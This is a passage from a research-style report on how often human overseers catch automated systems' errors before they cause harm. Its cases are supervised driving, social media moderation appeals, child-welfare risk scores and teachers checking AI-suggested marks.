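The 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the object. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

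To catch an error before it causes harm, a driver must be both attentive and ready to act. Drivers who look away will miss most sudden hazards, but making them look back at the road does not guarantee that they brake.

The 72 per cent rate may not apply to public roads. It could well be lower there, because most owners have no researcher reminding them to watch and may have driven thousands of miles without a failure, rather than 30 minutes. It could also be higher, because some drivers on the closed track may have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything, and they might be more careful when the obstacle is a lorry rather than a rubbish bag.

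### Failures that give no warning

The Volvo drivers got no alarm when the automation failed to respond, which researchers call a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied silent failures in a driving simulator with 48 experienced drivers, each of whom was due to face six. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle and the automated car kept going.

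Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 trials in the results table, or 15 per cent. Six automation failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 trials, so 70 are missing from the table. The share without a takeover would be 11 per cent if drivers took over in all of the missing trials, and 35 per cent if they took over in none.

The researchers counted the other 85 per cent as successes because the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, at which point the simulator paused. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time and needs at least 12 metres to stop, even with immediate hard braking. Some of the later takeovers would presumably have ended in a collision, so 85 per cent is an upper limit on the interception rate in those trials.

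The drivers also had good reason to expect failures, because they had practised a silent failure beforehand and then experienced several more in a single drive. They did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

Some drivers saw extra information projected onto the view ahead. Marking the objects the car had detected made drivers more aware of the situation, but the type of display had no clear direct effect on whether they took over. Drivers who instead saw the car's planned path reported more trust in the system than drivers without a display, even though the path led into the hazard in the failure trials.

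Wang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that compared supervising with ordinary driving. In one, drivers braked later after a silent failure than they did when driving manually. In the other, people busy with a second task responded more slowly and strayed further from their lane.

Much more research covers takeovers that the car requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews work on Level 3 cars, whose drivers may do something else until the car asks them to take over. The average time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the mean was about 1.1 seconds. The spread is wide partly because people take longer when they have more time, so a long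 takeover time does not always mean that the driver could not have responded faster.

These averages understate the problem for Level 2 drivers. A few drivers take far longer than the mean, and they are the ones who crash. The averages are also measured from the takeover request, but when the system fails without warning, the driver must first notice the failure. A driver who responded 2.72 seconds after the hazard came into view could have begun braking before impact in all 59 of the Autopilot crashes where the driver had at least five seconds, but not in the eight where the driver had less than two.

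### Cameras that watch the driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with monitoring systems. Older systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence that the driver is looking at the road. NHTSA found that drivers in the Autopilot crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen its controls on driver attention.

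Newer systems use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. The NTSB examined Ford's version after two fatal crashes in early 2024, in which Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. In both cases, a vehicle ahead had swerved around the stationary one moments earlier, much as in the Volvo experiment.

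In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the car's central screen for four seconds and glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each time. The glances were too short for him to recognise the danger, but each one reset the timer for the next alert. He had received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of those seconds.

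Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A system built to that standard should have warned the Ford driver in San Antonio about his pattern of glances. That warning might not have saved the Honda driver, since the two earlier alerts had not kept the Ford driver's eyes on the road.

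The camera system recorded the Philadelphia driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but an image shows her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone, the system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The driver was also impaired and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

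The NTSB recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA require monitoring systems that add up a driver's short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard.

Better cameras would catch drivers like these two, but the 21 Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the object and would probably have passed any gaze test. A system that measured readiness would need other signs. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) searched data from 54 of the Volvo participants for signs that could predict who would crash. It found three patterns of behaviour, all from before the object appeared, that were associated with whether a driver crashed. If these associations also hold in ordinary traffic, a car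 could identify an unready driver before a failure occurs.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles more of the driving than Autopilot, including traffic lights and lane changes, but the driver must still supervise it. NHTSA has two investigations into how it drives.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, so it has to recognise when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla has since updated the software and estimates that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a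 more detailed stage of investigation, in March 2026.

The other investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes. In March 2026, Electrek put the number of incidents at 58 and reported a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes. Each confirmed case of FSD running a red light is an AI error that the driver failed to stop. But nobody has published how often drivers braked in time when FSD was about to run a red light.

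Neither investigation had published a conclusion by September 2026, when *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) described both. The article reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had asked the government to act on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. A sleeping driver cannot catch the car's errors, but the videos cannot establish how often drivers fall asleep.

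NHTSA also investigates single crashes. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Teslas with driver assistance since 2016. The article covers a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, but investigators had not established the cause.

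### Whether supervised miles are safer

Tesla responds to such cases by saying that cars using FSD crash less often than cars without it. Its finance chief reportedly called them "10x safer" than human-driven cars, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". This argument is serious in principle, because pedestrians benefit from fewer crashes whether the software or the driver prevents them.

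A letter from two US senators (Senator Markey's office, 2026) disputes the comparison, largely on the basis of a Reuters investigation. The senators object that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. And Tesla's automatic crash reports can fail to arrive if a severe crash destroys the transmitter.

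The remaining objection is that Tesla's count may omit crashes that happen after a driver takes over and fails to prevent them. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Wang and Zhou estimate that when a car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at takeover, the conflict lasted more than five seconds in about a quarter of cases. Few of those conflicts would end in a crash, but Tesla's five-second window could exclude some that did.

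All four choices could make FSD look safer than it is. The letter contains no estimate of how much, so it gives reason to doubt Tesla's figure but does not show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

The NTSB cites a fairer comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which studied similar Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019. Cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than those with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The systems were much older than today's FSD. The study also counted crashes whether or not the systems were switched on, so it could have missed a benefit if owners seldom used them.

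Comparing manufacturers is harder still. Tesla filed 2,439 of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total. Much of the gap between Tesla and other manufacturers probably comes from how companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars automatically report many crashes to the company, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later.

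Even a perfectly measured crash rate would not show how well drivers supervise, because it also depends on how often the car makes errors. Suppose one car makes an error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if the driver did not intervene, and its driver catches 99 per cent of these errors. Another car makes such an error every 100,000 miles, and its driver catches 90 per cent. Both cars would crash once every million miles on average.

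The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report their mileage, the severity of crashes, and incidents such as traffic violations and sudden stops. Those figures would let the agency calculate crash rates for the first time, but not an interception rate, because the list does not include takeovers.

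## Content moderation and the decisions reversed on appeal

Social media companies remove posts that break the law or their own rules against things like nudity, hate speech and fraud. Software finds most of these posts and often removes them before any person has reviewed them. Users can challenge a removal, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish how often those challenges succeed, along with error rates for their software. Content moderation therefore has far more public data on corrected decisions than medicine or driving, but almost all of it covers corrections made after the decision took effect.

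### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* describes how the company moderates videos. Software screens each new video while only the uploader can see it. The software removes the video if it finds a clear violation, and sends it to a human moderator if it suspects a violation but is less sure. All other videos go public, and a moderator may review one later if somebody reports it or it becomes popular. A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to TikTok, and the DSA does not let platforms decide such complaints by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body.

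Moderation software can remove a permitted post or leave up a forbidden one. A person can catch these errors before they cause harm at only one step in the process.

| Step | Who decides | Can a person act before the error takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | Software | No |
| Queue for uncertain cases | Moderator | Yes, by clearing a post that the software wrongly suspected |
| Review after a report or many views | Moderator or software | No, people have already seen the post |
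| Complaint to the platform | Platform staff, with or without software | No, they can only undo the decision |
| Outside dispute body | Independent reviewers | No, and their decision does not bind the platform |

In the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content in the EU without human review, according to Social Media Today. The share rose to 94.1 per cent in the first half of 2026. By design, no moderator sees these posts before they are removed, so human review prevents none of the wrongful removals among them. An appeal can restore a post, but a video about a demonstration that night is of little use a week later. The *Transparency Report* from Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body, gives an average of 65 days per decision.

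### What platforms report about their software

Under the DSA, platforms send a "statement of reasons" for individual decisions to a public database and publish summary reports, which have had to follow a standard template since July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first standardised reports from eight platforms with the 630 million statements those platforms sent to the database for the second half of 2025.

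The template has entries for the software's accuracy (the share of all its decisions that are right), precision (here, the share of its removals that are right) and recall (the share of violating posts it catches).

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
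| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Taken literally, YouTube's recall of 0.0015 means that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules. Its accuracy could still be 98.9 per cent because violations are rare. The three figures imply that about 1.1 per cent of items broke the rules, so software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9 per cent accurate. But such a low recall is hard to believe because YouTube reports heavy use of automation, and it may have measured something else.

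The 84 per cent accuracy that Snapchat reported cannot describe the same decisions as its reported precision and recall. At that recall, the software catches 95 of every 100 violating posts and misses 5, and at that precision it also wrongly removes about 6 permitted posts. It is therefore right in 95 of these 106 decisions, or 90 per cent, and counting the permitted posts it correctly left alone could only raise that figure.

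TikTok's recall of 93.8 per cent equals the share of violating content it acted on without human review. If this is not a coincidence, the "recall" compares the software only with TikTok's own moderators and leaves out violations that both missed. The accuracy figure of 91.8 per cent also suggests this, since it is roughly the result of excluding every video that the software rightly passed.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also reports wrong removals as a share of all content on the two platforms, not only of the content it removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts this share at less than 0.1 per cent of what people produced in a quarter. TikTok removes about 0.5 per cent of what people upload worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If Meta removed the same share, almost a fifth of its removals could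 be wrong and the published rate would still be below 0.1 per cent. Meta's reported precision suggests that the true proportion is much lower.

### How often appeals succeed

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which analyses the standardised reports, found a higher rate in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints they decided.

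Reversal rates vary widely around the average. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of complaints, Snapchat in 11.8 per cent and YouTube in 9.6 per cent, while the online shop SHEIN did so in 93.5 per cent. The rate depends heavily on who complains, so Maynard is generous in calling it the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". A platform that receives many hopeless complaints will have a low reversal rate even if its moderation is poor, and YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same half-year. The rate also depends on how hard it is to complain. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not meet the DSA's requirements. If so, some Facebook and Instagram users with good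 cases may have given up.

Maynard counts only 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in six months, or one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided.

Appeals Centre Europe handled a large share of such disputes. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made 10,285 decisions, but it could examine the content in only 2,907 of them. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of those 2,907. It overturned 52 per cent of the removals it examined, 63 per cent of the decisions to leave content up, and about 35 per cent of account suspensions, though there were fewer than 150 suspension cases.

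In the other 7,378 disputes, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default, so these rulings do not indicate whether the platform had been right. Counting them as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59 to 88 per cent. If the platform had been right in all of them, the true rate would be 17 per cent. Maynard finds that outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5 per cent of decided disputes, and default rulings probably account for much of that.

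### How high precision can go with many reversals

TikTok says 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions were correct, yet it reversed the original decision in nearly half of the complaints it decided. Both figures can be true, because users appeal only a small share of decisions, and those with good reason to complain are much more likely to appeal.

Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts with a precision of 97.6 per cent, and then decides every appeal correctly.

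| | Wrong removals | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 24,000 | 976,000 |
| Share that users appeal | 50% | 1.5% |
| Appeals | 12,000 | 14,640 |

The platform reverses 12,000 of 26,640 appeals, or 45 per cent, although only 2.4 per cent of its removals were wrong. In general:

reversal rate = (*e* × *a*) ÷ (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

Here *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong removals that users appeal, and *b* is the share of correct removals that they appeal. The reversal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of precision. If precision were 80 per cent and users appealed 10 per cent of the wrong removals and 3 per cent of the correct ones, the platform would reverse about 45 per cent of appeals.

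TikTok's actual totals are harder to reconcile. It reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative, under its own rules, in the second half of 2025. If 97.6 per cent of them were correct, about 6.2 million were wrong. But 46.2 per cent of its 15.4 million complaints led to reversals, or about 7.1 million, which is more than there would be if every wronged user had appealed and won. Some of those reversals may concern moderators' decisions, or posts that TikTok had left up after somebody reported them, and the 97.6 per cent figure covers neither.

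How TikTok measures accuracy may explain the rest. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* names the outcome of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. In the following report, TikTok counted the automated decisions it had not overturned as accurate, which gave an accuracy of 98.6 per cent. If TikTok still measures accuracy this way, the 97.6 per cent means that it overturned 2.4 per cent of its automated decisions. That would fit well with the 7.1 million reversals, which equal 2.8 per cent of the 258.7 million actions.

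That method counts a wrong removal as correct if nobody contests it, so the figure is an upper limit on precision. If only half of the wronged users appealed, the true precision would be about 95 per cent. TikTok's worldwide figures also leave out wrong removals that were never reversed. The company removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8 per cent.

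TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025. For the next six months, TikTok reported 112 million removals. It probably changed what it counted, so the fall in accuracy from 99.2 to 97.6 per cent is not evidence that the software got worse.

### Whether a reversal corrects a machine or a person

The published reversal rates combine errors made by software with errors made by moderators. TikTok's software acts alone on about 94 per cent of violating content, but its share of reversals may be smaller because TikTok automates the clearest cases and gives moderators the doubtful ones. For example, if the software were wrong 2 per cent of the time and moderators 20 per cent, moderators would make 39 per cent of the errors despite making only 6 per cent of the decisions.

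The public database doesn't show how many of the decisions reversed on appeal were automated. Its statements include fields for automation, but nobody outside the platform can match a statement to a particular post and follow the decision through to its appeal. The automation fields are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their summary reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found that neither had marked any decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an earlier analysis of 439 million statements, found that platforms enforce the vast majority of decisions automatically. This is probably broadly right, but it doesn't give the split among reversed decisions.

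TikTok, at least, could separate the two, because its 2023 accuracy figure covered automated decisions only.

Some reversals correct two mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 70 per cent of the cases where the platform had left up content reported as hate speech. Software had presumably failed to remove the post, and the platform then rejected a user's report. Either a moderator or software could have made the second mistake.

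A reversal also does not necessarily correct an error. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system for sending contested posts to a panel, notes that moderators disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates". When a second moderator restores a borderline post, the first decision may have been just as defensible. Reversals are therefore a weaker standard for identifying errors than biopsy results or planted errors, especially for hate speech and harassment.

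### Moderators who see the model's label

Moderators who review the queue of uncertain cases can catch the software's errors, provided that its wrong labels do not sway their judgement. The participants in the closest experiments on this were not professional moderators.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data. Participants with a more negative attitude to AI changed more labels, both wrong and correct, so they had a higher interception rate and a higher false alarm rate than those who liked AI. They were also more accurate overall, because they let fewer errors through. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to what people did on the next seven, so they apparently did not adjust their checking to the AI's recent performance.

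Moderators might behave the same way, but a careful reader can find the right answer in a table, while moderators often have to judge tone or context. They may defer to a label more readily when they are unsure, or they may trust their own judgement more because they know the rules and have seen the software fail.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested how social media users judged whether posts were true when some of the images were labeled as AI-made. Participants kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabeled, human-made images. If moderators react similarly, a missing warning could make them less careful with a violating post, much as the students in the prescribing experiments overlooked dangers that the software had not flagged.

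*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposes having moderators write rules for when to trust the model, which then acts alone only on posts those rules cover. Moderators therefore step in before any decision takes effect, but they judge types of posts instead of each post, so errors inside a trusted category still go through.

TikTok uses a different arrangement for labelling videos. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a model's label if the model is very confident and otherwise asks a person. The label stands if that person agrees with the model, and if not, a second person decides between them. TikTok uses the labels to train its moderation models and to estimate how common violations are, not to remove videos directly.

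In this design, a wrong label that reaches human review stands unless two people in a row reject it. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and they judge independently, they catch 64 per cent of these wrong labels (0.8 × 0.8). The advantage is that they reject only 4 per cent of correct labels, since both people would have to be wrong (0.2 × 0.2). Chen and colleagues use a second person rather than a second model because models tend to give the same answer, even when it is wrong.

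Nobody reviews the confident labels individually, but quality staff check a random sample at the same rate as human labels. Random sampling avoids the bias of appeals, but the paper gives neither the sampling rate nor the share of errors the checks found.

TikTok set the confidence thresholds so that the combined labels would be at least as good as purely human ones. This cut human labour by 27 to 85 per cent, depending on the type of content. Manual labelling of sexually suggestive videos scored only 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

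### Staff numbers and seconds per video

Chen and colleagues report that a person takes between 35 and 80 seconds to label a video, but they do not say how many videos each person has to finish in a shift. The standardised EU reports do not show moderators' workload either, because they give the number of moderators for each language without relating it to the number of decisions.

TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in that half-year. Checking each one once, at 35 to 80 seconds, would take 1.0 to 2.3 million hours. If each moderator works 900 hours in six months, together they have about 3.4 million hours. Checking every removal would therefore take roughly 30 to 70 per cent of their time, and they would still have to deal with uncertain cases, user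 reports and complaints. The estimate is rough because the 35 to 80 seconds is for labelling a video for training data, and deciding whether to remove a video may take more or less time.

The DSA sets no minimum staffing. It "does not prescribe any specific rules" on moderation resources, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025), though platforms must enforce their rules diligently.

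*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measures how much hate speech moderation misses. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Users may have deleted some of the missing 20 per cent themselves, and account suspensions, which were certainly the platform's doing, accounted for only 8.6 per cent. Software and moderators had therefore caught at most a fifth of the hate speech, and most readers will have seen a tweet well before five months have passed.

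X, formerly Twitter, reported a recall of 98.7 per cent for late 2025. The two figures differ in period, ownership and the violations they cover, so comparing them does not prove X's figure wrong. But a platform that counts only the violations it knows about could report a recall near 100 per cent even if most hateful posts stayed up.

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets and moderators review them from the top. The models were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful, but half of all hateful tweets fell within the 3.2 per cent the models ranked highest. With the number of moderators the company had reported, the system prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate speech across six languages. It meaningfully protected English, French and German users but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese content effectively unmoderated.

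The simulation probably understates what a given number of moderators could do, because it assumed a slower review process than platforms are likely to use. But it also assumed moderators would act soon after a tweet appeared, which may be optimistic. Preventing 80 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied about 7.9 per cent. Most of the hateful tweets in the simulation got through because no moderator reached them in the queue, so making moderators more careful would have helped much less than hiring more of them.

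## Case workers and teachers checking automated scores

Child protection agencies and schools use software to produce scores, such as the risk that a child will end up in foster care or the mark a piece of schoolwork deserves. In the cases below, a person checks the score before it affects the child or pupil, whereas an appeal against a deleted post comes after the deletion.

### The fault in Allegheny County

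Child abuse hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to the family to investigate. Screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide since August 2016. One of its models estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

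Some of the displayed scores were wrong. The tool took its inputs from county databases at the time of the call, and a fault made some queries return zero whatever the true value. A family with a long history of child welfare cases could therefore be scored as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the same model produced from inputs recalculated afterwards. The study covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls where the law or an open investigation had already determined the decision.

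The fault occurred naturally, so the screeners were making decisions about real families and did not know that anyone would later check how they handled wrong scores. Besides the score, they knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history.

| What the tool displayed | Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All calls with the label | 66% |
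| "Mandatory" label | Calls that should not have had it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | All other calls | about 30% |

Screeners investigated 71 per cent of the high-risk calls that should have had the mandatory label. The share was about the same whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

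The results of the social workers' visits give some support to these decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the calls wrongly given the mandatory label, but they also declined 34 per cent of all calls with that label. The 43 per cent therefore overstates how often they caught the error, because they would probably have declined about a third of these calls anyway. Below the highest scores, overestimates made no clear difference to their decisions.

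This may be partly because a family wrongly scored zero often has something alarming in its records, which a screener can find by opening them. To catch an overestimate, the screener has to conclude that a family's history is less alarming than the score indicates, and then persuade a supervisor.

### Compensating without noticing

The screeners may have intercepted many errors without detecting any, because a screener who weighs the allegation and the records as well as the score will investigate more of the riskier families, even while believing every score is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not discover it.

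Screeners appear to have managed this while still using the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but their choice of calls followed the correct score more closely afterwards. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

That rise is hard to reconcile with the finding that the displayed score made no difference to these same calls. The tool may have led screeners to read the records more carefully in general, or screeners might have investigated the calls with badly wrong scores with or without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this because they could not reproduce the fault for calls from before the tool existed.

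The evidence on serious errors is also limited, because most displayed scores were right or nearly right. The study judged errors against the model's own corrected scores, which can themselves be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. A few of the corrected scores may also reflect information the county learned later, such as that a different adult was the suspected abuser. If some of that information came from investigations, the original scores for some calls would look too low because the county had investigated those calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

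Despite these reservations, this is the strongest evidence so far in this report that overseers can make up for an AI's errors in ordinary work. A randomised trial in another American county, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), makes the explanation more believable. It studied 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of social workers. The teams could consult a similar score for a random part of the sample, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

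Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate within each level of risk. The notes from their discussions suggest they paid more attention to things the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. Nobody counted wrong scores in this trial, so it doesn't show how often the teams caught them, but it shows that workers used the score without simply following it.

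GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives an example of this reasoning from Allegheny County. One worker looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that somebody's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model's inputs include criminal records, so this worker was deliberately discounting information that could affect the score.

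### Greek teachers and the harsh mark

A teacher checking a mark has an easier job than a screener, at least when the right answers are known. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the job easier still by giving teachers a list of which answers were correct. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of work each, in the teacher's own subject, with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

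The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers graded work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was harsh, while others graded work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so it was lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

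| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. The published figure is 22 per cent, which is the adjusted difference divided by the average distance for a colleague's mark. The raw averages differ by 14 per cent.

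When the mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference. This estimate is so imprecise that its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But the two effects differed significantly in a model that combined both groups, so the difference between them is probably real.

Teachers were worse at catching lenient errors than harsh ones, even though the AI label made a difference only to harsh errors. The fair mark was 8 where the error was harsh and 2 where it was lenient, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Dividing the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark by 3 therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the error remained. For harsh errors, about 53 per cent remained when the mark came from the AI and 46 per cent when it came from a colleague. For lenient errors, the figures were 60 and 64 per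 cent.

None of these figures is an interception rate, because an average correction of 50 per cent could mean that half of the teachers corrected the mark fully and the rest left it alone, or that every teacher moved it halfway. Some teachers may also have disagreed that one correct answer in five is worth exactly 2 points, though the result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. As in some of the trials with clinicians, no group marked without advice, so the marks the teachers would have given unaided are unknown.

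Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect to the teachers' opinion of the grader. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the effect for harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because they overlap. They suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent.

This explanation is weaker than the main result. The teachers gave their opinions after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. In the paper, teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh, which does not fit the idea that they deferred because they thought it more able. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called the gap between the teachers' opinions and their behaviour the most surprising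 finding and said that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some differences between groups are uncertain, but there is no sign here that familiarity with technology makes people better at checking it.

### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

EduPanel uses a language model to rate teaching videos. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well people check its ratings. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own score.

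The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 26 planted errors and 12 experts, which gave 312 chances to catch an error.

The experts caught 44 per cent of the AI's wrong scores, meaning that they gave them one of the two lowest agreement ratings. They also gave one of those ratings to 10 per cent of its correct scores. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7, so the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones fairly well but leaned towards accepting the AI's scores.

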